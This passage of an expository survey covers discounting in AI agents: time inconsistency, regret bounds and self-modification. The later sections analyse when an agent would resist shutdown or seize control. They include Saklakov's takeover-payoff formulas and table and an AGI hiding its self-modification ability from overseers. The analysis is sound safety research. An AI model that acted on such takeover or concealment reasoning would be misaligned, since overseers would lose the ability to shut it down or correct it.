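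This example is extreme. Lattimore and Hutter point out that many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, yet serious inconsistency seems rare among them, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing while the player waits. They also prove that nearly consistent weights cause little regret.

An agent that can predict its own behaviour need not wait forever. If the two-step agent expects to collect at the next step, it waits now, because the next reward is larger and still inside its window. If it expects to wait at the next step, it collects now, because any later reward would fall outside the window. The agent could therefore collect at odd-numbered steps and wait at even-numbered ones, or do the reverse. One pattern gives it a reward of 1/2 and the other gives it 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a single answer as another reason to use consistent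 weights.

Strotz called this approach "consistent planning", meaning that a person considers only plans they will actually follow. He also described an alternative, precommitment, in which a person restricts their own later choices. He did this himself by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest. An AI agent that foresaw that it would reverse its plans would have a similar motive to restrict what it could do later.

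### Fixed final dates

A fixed final date gives the agent a hard cutoff, like a moving window, but keeps its plans consistent. Every date up to the final date counts equally, and the weights never change. If the final date is t = 9, the agent in the waiting example plans from the start to collect 10/11, or 0.91, at t = 9, and does so.

| Weights | Based on | Consistent in every environment? | Result in the waiting example |
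|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Delay or date | Yes | Collects 0.75 at t = 2 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 0.2n) for a delay of n | Delay | No | Collects 0.67 at t = 1, as planned |
| Window of two steps | Delay | No | Never collects |
| Final date at t = 9 | Date | Yes | Collects 0.91 at t = 9 |

The hyperbolic agent keeps to its plan in this environment, even though it reverses its choice between $100 and $110. Inconsistent discount weights make an agent change its plans only in some environments, so an agent that keeps its plans during testing may still have inconsistent weights.

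The disadvantage of a fixed final date is that the designer must choose it in advance. On its first day, an agent with a one-year deadline is completely patient within the year, but on the day before the deadline it cares about only that day and the next. To keep using the agent, its operators have to set a new deadline, which changes the relative weights it gives to different days. If they extend the deadline by ten steps each time it is about to arrive, the agent in the waiting example postpones collecting at every extension, as it would with a moving window.

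### Stationarity, time invariance and consistency

Discussions of time inconsistency often run together three properties that Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines separately.

- Preferences are stationary if moving two rewards earlier or later by the same amount never changes which one the agent prefers, when it judges both cases at the same time.
- They are time-invariant if the agent ranks rewards by their delay and gives the same answer whenever someone asks. Someone who prefers $110 in five weeks to $100 in four weeks will say the same about those delays next month.
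- They are time-consistent if the agent's ranking of two rewards on fixed dates never changes as the dates approach.

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a person's preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and that today they prefer $110 in week 5 to $100 in week 4. By time invariance, in week 4 they will prefer $110 in week 9 to $100 in week 8, because the delays are the same. By stationarity, they will still prefer the larger payment if both payments move four weeks earlier. So in week 4 they will prefer $110 in week 5 to $100 immediately, as they did at the start.

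Exponential weights with a constant γ are stationary, time-invariant and consistent. Hyperbolic weights have only one of these properties, which is time invariance if they depend on the delay to a reward and consistency if they depend on its date. An agent that discounts exponentially can also be stationary but inconsistent if its γ changes over time. Designers who raise γ as they come to trust an agent could therefore cause it to abandon its earlier plans. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 plans to take $100 instead of waiting one step for $110, but it will wait if its designers raise γ to 0.99 before it chooses.

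Halevy tested the three properties by offering students payments of about $100. The students chose between payment now and in one week, and between payment in four and five weeks. Four weeks later they faced the second choice again, when the earlier payment had become immediate. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time-consistent, and 15 of those had non-stationary preferences. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had stationary preferences that had changed between the two sessions. Only three students fitted the standard account, in which people have time-invariant preferences and are more impatient about immediate payments.

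Treating answers that differ by up to a dollar as equal raises the consistent share from 48% to 60%. Some students may also have been more eager for immediate money on one of the two days because they were short of cash. Even so, the experiment shows that a questionnaire given on a single day, whether to a student or a language model, can test only stationarity and can't establish time-consistency.

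Millner (2018) shows that a group of people with different discount factors can choose consistently over time if it gives up time invariance.

### What Koopmans's axioms add

Strotz assumed that people maximise a weighted sum and asked which weights would keep their plans consistent. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started instead from a ranking of consumption programmes, without assuming any weights, and asked what follows if the ranking meets a few simple conditions. Each programme specifies what someone consumes in every period of an infinite future.

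His conditions are that small changes to a programme change its utility only slightly, that consumption in the first period matters, that the periods do not complement one another, that there is a best and a worst programme, and that the ranking is stationary. Stationarity means that if two programmes have the same consumption in the first period, removing that period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which programme is better.

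Koopmans showed that these conditions imply impatience (a preference for earlier satisfaction), at least for broad classes of programmes, even though none of them assumes it. The reason is easiest to see when a programme's value is the utility of its first period plus γ times the value of the rest. Adding the same opening period to two programmes n times multiplies the difference in their values by γⁿ. If γ were above 1, this difference would eventually exceed the difference between the best and worst programmes, which is impossible. If γ were 1, a programme slightly better in every period would be infinitely better overall, which is also impossible, so γ must be below 1.

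Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) fixed technical problems in Koopmans's original analysis, including an unintended restriction to bounded utility. A more basic limitation is that his axioms describe a ranking made at one time. They guarantee that an agent will keep its plans only if it uses the same ranking at every later time, a condition Halevy calls time invariance.

Stationarity is also harder to defend than time-consistency. Someone may prefer to have champagne rather than cake on their birthday, but cake rather than champagne a week before it. This violates stationarity, but the person's preference for each date never changes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes that time-consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

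### Does rationality require a constant discount factor?

The best argument for a constant discount factor γ is that it gives the agent one plan that stays best at every later time. Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015), in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, see no reason why discount rates should be constant, and note that market interest rates differ between short and long loans. But they show that if the rate varies with the length of the delay, each later self has its own best plan, so calling a plan "optimal" no longer settles what the agent should do. Strotz did not think it irrational for people to disagree with their earlier selves, provided they took the likely disagreement into account.

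Even if rationality does require consistency, it doesn't follow that γ must be constant. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the discount factor can also depend on the agent's situation and action. He considers preferences over prospects, each of which combines a starting state with a policy for acting from then on, and assumes that these preferences do not depend on the date or on how the agent reached the state. He then adopts seven axioms:

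- Four are standard axioms of choice under risk, from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They require preferences that do not contradict one another or run in circles, that survive mixing both options with the same third option, and that never treat one outcome as infinitely better than another.
- Two policies that lead to the same behaviour from a given state are equally good there.
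- Taking an action does not change how the agent ranks plans for what comes after it.
- What the agent does in the very distant future makes a vanishingly small difference.

From these axioms, Pitis derives a version of the usual formula for the value of a plan:

value now = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected value afterward

The derivation resembles Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. The agent must rank its later plans the same way before and after it acts. Under the standard axioms, two ways of assigning value that produce the same ranking can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant. The constant is the reward R, and the multiple is the discount factor Γ. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state s and action a.

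Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks forever beside a cliff on one of three parallel paths. Staying forever on the low path is worth 100, on the high path 50, and on the middle path 0. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Jumping from the middle path to the low path is worth 80 if the agent does it immediately and 70 if it waits one step. Going from the high path to the low path is worth 70 if the agent does it as fast as possible and 60 if it delays by one step.

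No constant γ fits all these values if rewards depend only on the agent's path and action. Matching the values of jumping now and jumping later requires a reward of 60 − 70γ for each step on the high path and 70 − 80γ for each step on the middle path. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth 10 more than staying on the high path for any γ, but it should be worth 50 less. The values fit if Γ is 0.5 for each step along the high path, 0.875 for each step along the middle path and 0.9 for everything else.

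Γ can exceed 1 for some actions. In one variant, Γ is 1.2 for each attempt to stay on the high path, but half the time the agent slips to the middle path. The chance of staying up shrinks faster than the weight on later rewards grows, so always trying to stay has a finite value of 182.5. Earlier writers ruled out factors above 1 by requiring every imaginable sequence of actions to have a bounded value. Pitis objects that an agent need not value sequences that can't happen.

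Pitis also proves a result that matters more for safety. For any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have a best policy, and for any constant γ of at least 0 but less than 1, some reward function makes the same policy best. The reward for each action has to include enough of its long-term value. In the cliff example at γ = 0, the agent could receive 80 for jumping from the middle path and 70 for staying one more step, and would jump without looking ahead. A low discount factor therefore does not stop an agent from pursuing long-term objectives if its rewards already reflect distant consequences.

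Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences over finite histories of observations and actions would make this true. They add their own axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

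The new axiom specifies how a preference changes when the same step is added before both options. Suppose an agent prefers history A to history B by 10 units. If a step with a discount factor of 0.9 comes before both, the agent must prefer A by 9 units. Each kind of step can have its own discount factor between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus that step's discount factor times the value of the rest. Using the same discount factor, γ, for every step is a special case. The upper limit of 1 is part of the axiom, so the theorem is not an independent argument against giving later rewards more weight.

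Both theorems apply only to agents whose preferences satisfy the standard axioms, and some sensible goals do not. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit can violate these axioms. An agent told to produce as much as possible while keeping expected accidents below some number has a goal of this kind.

For goals that do fit, γ could vary instead of the designer setting a calendar deadline. The designer could set γ to 0.999 while the agent works on a task and to 0 for the step that completes it, so that nothing after the task has any weight. The agent's plans would stay consistent, and nobody would have to guess how long the task will take. But the agent would have some control over its own discounting. If it receives one unit of reward per step while the task is open, keeping the task open forever is worth 1,000, so it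 will never finish unless the reward for finishing is at least that much.

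## How much inconsistency can an agent tolerate?

In the waiting example, where the reward grows the longer the agent waits, inconsistent weights did not harm the hyperbolic agent, but they caused the agent with a two-step window to get no reward. Lattimore and Hutter measure this harm as regret, the value an agent loses because its later selves change the plan, calculated using its first self's weights. A "self" is the agent at one step, with the weights it uses at that step.

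### The continuity theorem

D(j, k) measures how far the selves at steps j and k disagree. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights they give to each date still ahead of both. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two selves' valuations of any plan for those dates differ by at most D(j, k).

Now let T be a step by which the first self's best plan has at most ε of its value left to come. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem states that

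regret ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T)

Roughly speaking, each term D(k, k + 1) limits what the agent can lose when one self hands over to the next. Rounding errors therefore do little damage. If γ = 0.99 and each self gets every weight wrong by up to one part in a million, the regret is at most about 0.02, out of a possible 99.

Small differences can still add up, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the regret nearly equals the bound. The agent cares about every step up to a fixed end except the current one. For example, it might give each of the next 100 steps a weight of 0.01. At any step it can start a task that yields a reward of almost 1 per step from then on, or wait and start one that yields very slightly more. Waiting forfeits the current step's reward, but the current self gives that reward no weight, so it waits, and so does every later self.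 Successive selves disagree about the weight of only one step, by 0.01. Over 100 steps these disagreements add up to 1, and the agent loses nearly all of the value it could have obtained.

The theorem is useful only if all the weights are on a common scale. Suppose a designer writes exponential weights by delay, so that every self gives its current reward a weight of 1. At each step, the weights of all the remaining dates rise by a total of 1. With γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds 100 after 100 steps, which is more than the agent could ever earn, even though the agent is consistent and its regret is zero. Since rescaling never changes a self's choices, the designer should first shrink each later self's weights to match the first self's as closely as possible. Lattimore and Hutter write exponential weights as γᵗ, where t is the date, so the selves' weights no longer differ.

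The same method can bound the regret when designers change an agent's discount factor. If they raise γ from 0.99 to 0.991 after the first step, and the agent's earlier and later selves give the next date the same weight, the regret is at most about 11 out of 99. If they raise it to 0.999 instead, the bound is about 880, which guarantees nothing because the regret cannot exceed 99.

### Cutting off the distant future

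Many planning programs look only a fixed number of steps ahead, which makes exponential weights inconsistent. Suppose an agent gives date t a weight of γᵗ but ignores everything outside a window of H steps, counting the current one. Each time the window moves forward one step, it includes one new date, and the agent's preferences before and after the move conflict only over that date.

The first self gives no weight to anything after step H, so T can be H + 1 and ε can be 0. The disagreements between successive selves then add up to γ^(H+1)(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). The term D(1, H + 1) is equally large, because the self at step H + 1 cares about H dates that the first self ignored. The regret is therefore at most

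2γ^(H+1)(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)

The most the first self could earn is γ(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), so the bound is a share 2γ^H of that maximum. At γ = 0.99 it falls as follows:

| Window H (steps) | Most the first self could earn | Bound on regret | Bound as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 46 | 73% |
| 200 | 86 | 23 | 27% |
| 500 | 98 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 0.009 | 0.009% |

Guaranteeing a loss below 1% requires a window of 528 steps, or more than five effective horizons. A window shorter than the half-life of 69 steps gives no guarantee. This is a problem for a designer who wants to use a hard cut-off as a safeguard. By step 528 the weights have fallen to 0.5%, so cutting them off there removes very little. A cut-off at step 100 removes much more, but the agent might then lose a lot of value by abandoning its plans.

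The bound is for the worst case, but many environments are milder. In the waiting example, an agent with γ = 0.99 and a window of 100 steps collects after eight or nine steps, just as it would without the cut-off. Discounting makes further waiting unattractive long before the cut-off matters.

### Naive, committed and game-playing agents

The continuity theorem assumes that the agent follows whichever plan looks best at each step, without foreseeing that it will change its mind. Economists call such an agent naive. Strotz described the alternatives, precommitment and consistent planning.

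*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares the three with an example about a gym. An agent that weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. If it buys the membership, it can exercise at the next step, for a reward of −16, and receive a reward of 30 one step later. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home. But once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to leave.

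A naive agent buys the membership, then goes home instead of exercising, and gets −1. A committed agent exercises and gets 1. An agent that foresees its change of mind but cannot commit goes home without buying and gets 0. The naive agent's regret is 2 and the foresighted agent's is 1, measured by the first self's weights.

Commitment usually requires a device that changes the later self's options. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, knowing they will be tempted in the evening. In the gym example, a contract with a fine of 2 for leaving would be enough. Leaving would then be worth −2 and exercising −1, so the agent would exercise and never pay the fine. A computer program could commit without a contract by storing its first self's discount weights and continuing to use them,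 which would amount to date-based discounting.

Naivety can be very harmful when the agent can postpone something repeatedly. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) gives the example of a smoker who multiplies a cost t periods away by 1/(1 + t). The cost of quitting grows by about 65% per period, and a smoker who never quits bears the full cost at death. Quitting now costs 1, but quitting in one period seems to cost only 1.65/2 = 0.82, so the smoker always plans to quit one period later. With ten periods to live, the final cost is about 148. Even discounted back to the first period, that is 13.5 instead of the planned 0.82.

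Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent that kept postponing its own plan, even though it knew exactly how its environment worked. At every step it could take a reward of 4 or start on a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. At one of the 11 hyperbolic settings they tried, the agent always planned to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one. It did this at all 200 steps and earned 792, when it could have earned 33,000. Consistency alone did not guarantee success either. Exponential agents always followed their plans, but those with γ of 0.4 or less also earned only 792, because they discounted the large reward too heavily to set off for it.

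### Several equilibria

An agent that foresees its changes of mind can treat its choices as a game between its selves at different time steps. Each self chooses the action for one step and judges the outcome by its own discount weights. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a plan that covers every possible situation and gives no self, in any situation, a way to gain by changing its own action while the others keep to the plan.

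If the game has a last step, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backward. Suppose the smoker decides once per period. With one or two periods left, waiting until death seems to cost less than quitting. With three left, waiting seems to cost 4.48/4 = 1.12, so the smoker quits. With four or five left, the smoker waits, knowing that the self with three periods left will quit. The pattern repeats every three periods, so a smoker with ten periods left waits once and then quits. Foresight reduces the cost from 13.5 to 0.82 without a commitment device.

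Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists even without a last step, under the same conditions that guarantee a best policy. They assume that all rewards stop after some step, which lets them work backward. They then make that step later and later and show that some of the resulting plans approach a limit. This limit is an equilibrium of the endless game because what happens very late hardly affects any self's choice.

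There can be more than one equilibrium, as the two-step agent in the waiting example showed. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) studies successive governments that decide how much a country saves, and finds a continuous range of equilibria that lead to different levels of wealth. How much each government wants to save depends on what it expects later governments to do, and the governments have no way to coordinate these expectations. The paper suggests selecting the equilibrium that all the governments would agree on, which is the one that leads to the most wealth. It also cites results by Harris and Laibson in which the equilibrium is unique when discounting is close enough to exponential.

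An AI agent's overseers might therefore know its reward, its weights and its environment and still be unable to predict what it will do. Huang and Nguyen-Huu partly solve this by starting from some initial behaviour, working out each self's best response to it, and repeating. Under certain conditions this process settles on an equilibrium, but different starting points can lead to different ones. If an AI agent reasoned this way, its plan might depend on habits it acquired in training.

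Overseers would also find it harder to infer an inconsistent agent's goals from its behaviour. Someone who sees the agent decline a gym membership cannot tell whether it dislikes exercise or expects to lose its resolve. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that even unlimited observations of an agent that discounts non-exponentially can leave its reward too uncertain for an observer to work out which policy would be best under exponential discounting. They study how to learn human preferences, but their proof also applies to AI agents that discount this way.

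Planning with inconsistent weights also takes more computation, because an algorithm can no longer calculate the value of a situation from the value of the next one in the usual way. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, simulated an AI that decides when to encourage people to pursue a distant goal. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically. When the AI had to learn how their environment worked, it did better by treating them as exponential discounters with a carefully chosen γ than by modelling them correctly. The tests were small, but they suggest that a consistent approximation can be more useful than an accurate inconsistent model.

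### Why a hyperbolic agent might freeze its weights

An agent that can edit its own program can commit itself directly. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-like abilities, that gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). The AGI can make its later selves use 1/(1 + t + m) instead, where m is the number of periods since the change. Each later self then gives every date the same weight that the original self gave it.

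In the paper's example, the agent will choose on Tuesday between 16 units that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it plans to wait. Without the change, it would value them at 16 and 15 on Tuesday and take the 16. With the change, m is 1 on Tuesday, so the values are still 8 and 10 and it waits.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems tend to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, and that they will usually protect those functions from change. Hyperbolic discounting complicates this argument because an agent that preserves its hyperbolic formula lets its later selves overturn its plans. The agent has to change the formula to preserve what it wants now.

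Freezing the weights would make hyperbolic discounting less effective at keeping an agent short-sighted. On day 1,000, an agent with the original formula would give up one unit of reward only for more than 1,001 units 1,000 days later. The frozen agent would do so for slightly more than 2, because its weights are tied to dates and decline more slowly at later dates. Freezing also removes an accidental protection, since the original agent might indefinitely postpone the costly first step of a long scheme, much as Lamont's agent kept postponing its path to the large reward.

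Lamont and colleagues also tested an agent whose date-based weights flatten in a similar way. It took only small rewards for about 100 steps, then occasionally collected the large one, and eventually pursued it all the time. An agent with frozen weights could likewise seem short-sighted in early testing and become patient later.

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not freeze its weights, at least at first:

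- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
- It may dislike such changes in themselves, or find that they conflict with its other goals.
- It may bind its later selves in other ways, such as by reducing their intelligence or corrupting their information.
- It may hide its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer control it.
- It may have something more urgent to do, such as capturing resources that are moving out of reach as the universe expands.
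- It may lack a reliable measure of elapsed time, because clocks run at different rates at very high speeds or in strong gravity.

Several of these are not very reassuring. An agent that delays the change to avoid alarming its overseers still has a motive to make it, and weakening its later selves could make it unreliable in other ways. The problem of measuring time also has a more ordinary version. The frozen formula depends on m, the time of the change, so two copies of an agent with different records of m will discount differently.

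A naive agent has no motive to constrain its later selves, because it does not expect them to disagree with it. An agent whose choices reverse only because its forecasts improve as events get closer has no such motive either, since it would rather let its better-informed later self decide. But an agent capable enough to edit itself may also be able to foresee its reversals, and some language models appear to discount hyperbolically, which can reverse choices even when forecasts stay the same.

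Fear of its successors might also keep the agent from modifying itself. *AI will not want to self improve* (2026) argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will probably avoid doing so, because more capable systems could threaten them too. That argument applies less well to freezing discount weights, which does not require a more capable successor and brings the successor's goals closer to the agent's own.

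### Does an exponential agent have a reason to change itself?

Exponential discounting gives an agent no reason to bind its later selves, because they already agree with it. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting the naive, committed and game-playing approaches all lead to optimal policies. The agent may still have reasons to change itself that don't come from discounting.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that discount exponentially and can rewrite their own goals at any step. What such an agent does depends on how it evaluates the future:

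- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by whatever goals it will have then. Its best option is to adopt a goal that gives every outcome the maximum score. A chess-playing agent of this kind that found a way to edit its goals would stop caring about chess.
- An ignorant agent does not take into account that changing itself will affect its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.
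- A realistic agent predicts how a change would affect its later actions and judges the results by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that it makes only changes that leave its later actions just as good by those goals.

So exponential discounting protects an agent's goals only if the agent is realistic. The theorem does not cover hyperbolic agents, but a realistic hyperbolic agent would freeze its weights. In the gym example, the best plan the agent can count on is worth 0 without freezing and 1 with it.

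Other people's behaviour can also give an exponential agent a reason to change. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent vulnerable to blackmail that could protect itself by visibly acquiring a dislike of giving in. Changes to γ are another exception. *Markov decision processes with time-varying geometric discounting* studies agents that discount exponentially at every step, but with a factor that varies over time, and treats their successive selves as players in a game. An agent that expects its operators to raise γ therefore has a reason to lock γ at its current value. In the earlier choice between $100 now and $110 one step later, a change that made an agent with γ = 0.9 wait would cost it $1 by its current weights. This is a small case of the problem Everitt and colleagues identify, that a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct its goals.

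Even a realistic agent with a constant γ may drift if it makes small mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available value by up to ε. If it can rewrite itself freely and nobody corrects it, the value it could be losing from step t onward, measured at step t, is as much as

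min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the later harm from a bad change. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a change that causes a loss of 1 unit about 460 steps later looks like an error of only 0.01 today. In the worst case, after about 920 steps the agent loses everything it could still earn, or after only about 66 steps if γ = 0.9. By contrast, Tětek and colleagues find that if an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong discount factor, the ability to modify itself does not increase its worst-case loss.

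These are worst cases, and a real agent's mistakes might partly cancel out. But they count against using a very low discount factor as a safeguard for an agent that can modify itself, because the more an agent discounts the future, the less reason it has to avoid changes that will corrupt its goals later.

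## Does discounting weaken the motive to seize power or resist shutdown?

An agent can usually achieve more of its goals if it keeps running, whatever those goals are. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Money, computing power and influence also help with most goals. But an agent has to make the effort first and gets the benefits later, so heavy discounting should reduce the effort it will make for any of them.

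### The price of staying on

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to keep it unpressed. The proof assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering with the button. In practice, interfering takes time and resources that the agent could use for its task, and one might hope this would deter it.

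His Third Theorem concerns how much cost the agent will bear. It represents how well the agent achieves its goals at each step by a number, the utility of that step, and it has five conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options it has.
- Two histories are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent (completeness).
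- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity).
- It has some patience. In at least one situation, it would give up some utility for a larger amount later, and would turn down extra utility that cost it too much later.

The proof compares two histories that are identical up to some step, after which the agent either keeps running or shuts down. Suppose the agent prefers to keep running. Because it is patient, it likes a third history even better, in which it gives up some utility early on and gains more after the point where it would have shut down. By transitivity, it prefers this third history to shutdown, so it will sacrifice early utility to stay on. If it prefers to shut down, the same reasoning shows that it will sacrifice early utility to get the shutdown button pressed. If it is indifferent, it will make a sacrifice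 for either outcome, depending on which opportunity it gets. A more patient agent will make a larger sacrifice.

Thornley's example is an agent that tries to discover facts. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down at once and running for one more step without finding anything. It will then give up the 50 facts if doing so prevents a shutdown and lets it find the 101.

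An exponential discounter gives up 50 facts now to stay on and find 101 at the next step if 101γ is more than 50, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.5. At γ = 0.4, the agent takes the 50 facts and lets the shutdown happen. But this assumes that staying on gains it only one more productive step. If it could find 101 facts at every later step, it would give up to 101 × γ/(1 − γ) facts to stay on. This is about 67 at γ = 0.4, 909 at γ = 0.9 and 9,999 at γ = 0.99, so even the agent with γ = 0.4 would now give up the 50.

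Thornley considers training impatient agents with a discounted reward, which he says "seems promising". His reservation is that making an agent more patient makes it more useful but also willing to give up more to control its shutdown button. An agent with no patience at all would care only about the result of its next action, and he expects it to look as if it were "flailing wildly", unless its trainers look ahead for it by rewarding each step for its expected long-term value. For him, the key question is whether people can always ensure that the agent would lose more by interfering with the button than it is willing to give up.

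Designers could also build patient agents with incomplete preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can plan patiently for as long as it runs without preferring to run longer. Thorstad objects that this also makes it less useful. In one small grid game, an ordinary agent presses a button that extends the game from two steps to five, so that it can collect two coins instead of one. An agent trained to have the incomplete preferences leaves the game's length to chance, and would do so however many coins the longer game offered.

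### How far ahead must an agent look before takeover pays?

Saklakov models an agent that earns a reward of r at each step and faces a probability p per step that its overseers will shut it down for good. It can instead take over. This has a one-time cost of C and uses up the current step, but the agent then earns r at every later step with no risk of shutdown. The two options are worth:

cooperating: r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

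taking over: γr/(1 − γ) − C

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C. The agent therefore takes over if the cost C is below 48.75, or almost 49 steps of reward.

If C = 0, the two options are equally good when (1 − p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. The only solution below 1 is

γ = (1 − √p)/(1 − p)

and an agent with a higher discount factor takes over. Since 1 − p equals (1 − √p)(1 + √p), this critical factor is also 1/(1 + √p), which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p steps. For a shutdown risk of 1% per step, the critical horizon is 11 steps. For a risk of 0.01% it is 101 steps, and for 25% it is only 3.

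Overseers who are quicker to shut an agent down therefore need a more impatient agent. They may also be unable to hold the shutdown probability p fixed. Saklakov points out that overseers who realise the agent would gain from a takeover have reason to shut it down first, and that an agent that expects this has more reason to act. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) notes that models of shutdown commonly treat this probability as an external input.

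Saklakov's formula also limits how much reward the agent will give up to avoid shutdown, whatever the shutdown risk. Even if shutdown at the next step is certain, the agent will give up no more than its effective horizon minus two, in steps of reward, which is 8 steps at γ = 0.9, 98 at γ = 0.99 and 998 at γ = 0.999. This limit is useful if designers also train the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley worries that such an aversion might be too weak, or might cover only the methods of interference that came up in training. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces how strong the aversion has to be, though it doesn't fill gaps in what the aversion covers. At γ = 0.9, an aversion worth 10 steps of reward would be enough at any shutdown risk, but the same aversion would be far too weak at γ = 0.99 and a risk of 1%.

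These limits depend on the model's generous assumptions that takeover always succeeds, takes one step, and sets the agent back by a fixed amount. The table keeps the shutdown risk at 1% and relaxes two of these assumptions, one at a time. In the fourth column, a takeover attempt sets the agent back only by the lost step, but failure leads to immediate shutdown. In the last column, takeover always succeeds but earns the agent nothing for several steps, during which nobody can shut it down.

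| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Highest cost worth paying (steps of reward) | Lowest chance of success worth trying | Longest takeover worth attempting (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.2 | 88% | 3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 48.75 | 51% | 68 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 908 | 9% | about 2,400 |

Heavier discounting makes an agent much less willing to attempt a risky or slow takeover. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a 9% chance of success is enough to justify an attempt, because the agent expects to lose most of its future to shutdown anyway. With γ = 0.95, the agent would attempt a takeover only if it were nearly certain to succeed.

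Other changes to the model make discounting look weaker. The critical horizon of 11 steps exists only because the agent misses one step of reward during a takeover. If it could take over without missing that step, any agent with γ above zero would do so, however small the shutdown risk. The model also assumes that the agent earns no more after a takeover than before. If control doubled its reward, an agent with an effective horizon of more than two steps would take over at C = 0 even if nobody planned to shut it down.

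### What the power-seeking theorems say about patience

Saklakov assumes an agent that earns reward only while it runs. Other researchers have studied how many of an agent's possible goals would lead it to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define an agent's power in a situation as its average ability to achieve many different goals from there. For each possible reward function, they take the discounted reward that the best policy would earn, leave out the reward of the current state, and rescale the result to an average per step. They then average over reward functions.

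Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state stays there forever and receives that state's reward, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either one picks the better one, so its power is 2/3. Neither number depends on the discount factor, because even an agent that looks only one step ahead benefits from having a choice. Discounting therefore does not remove the difference in power between being on and being off.

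Turner and colleagues prove that, for every discount factor γ, a state that offers more options gives at least as much power under most reward functions, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. "Most" here means that if the rewards of any reward function are rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

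The share of reward functions for which an optimal agent avoids shutdown depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose an agent can either shut down or walk through a doorway into a room with nine places where it could stay forever, and every state has a random reward. At γ = 0, it compares only the rewards for shutting down and for standing in the doorway, so it shuts down half the time. As γ approaches 1, it shuts down only if shutdown has a higher reward than all nine places, which happens one time in ten. Turner and colleagues' strongest results about shutdown apply to this limit, in which the agent maximises its average reward. Their conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else is also about γ close to 1.

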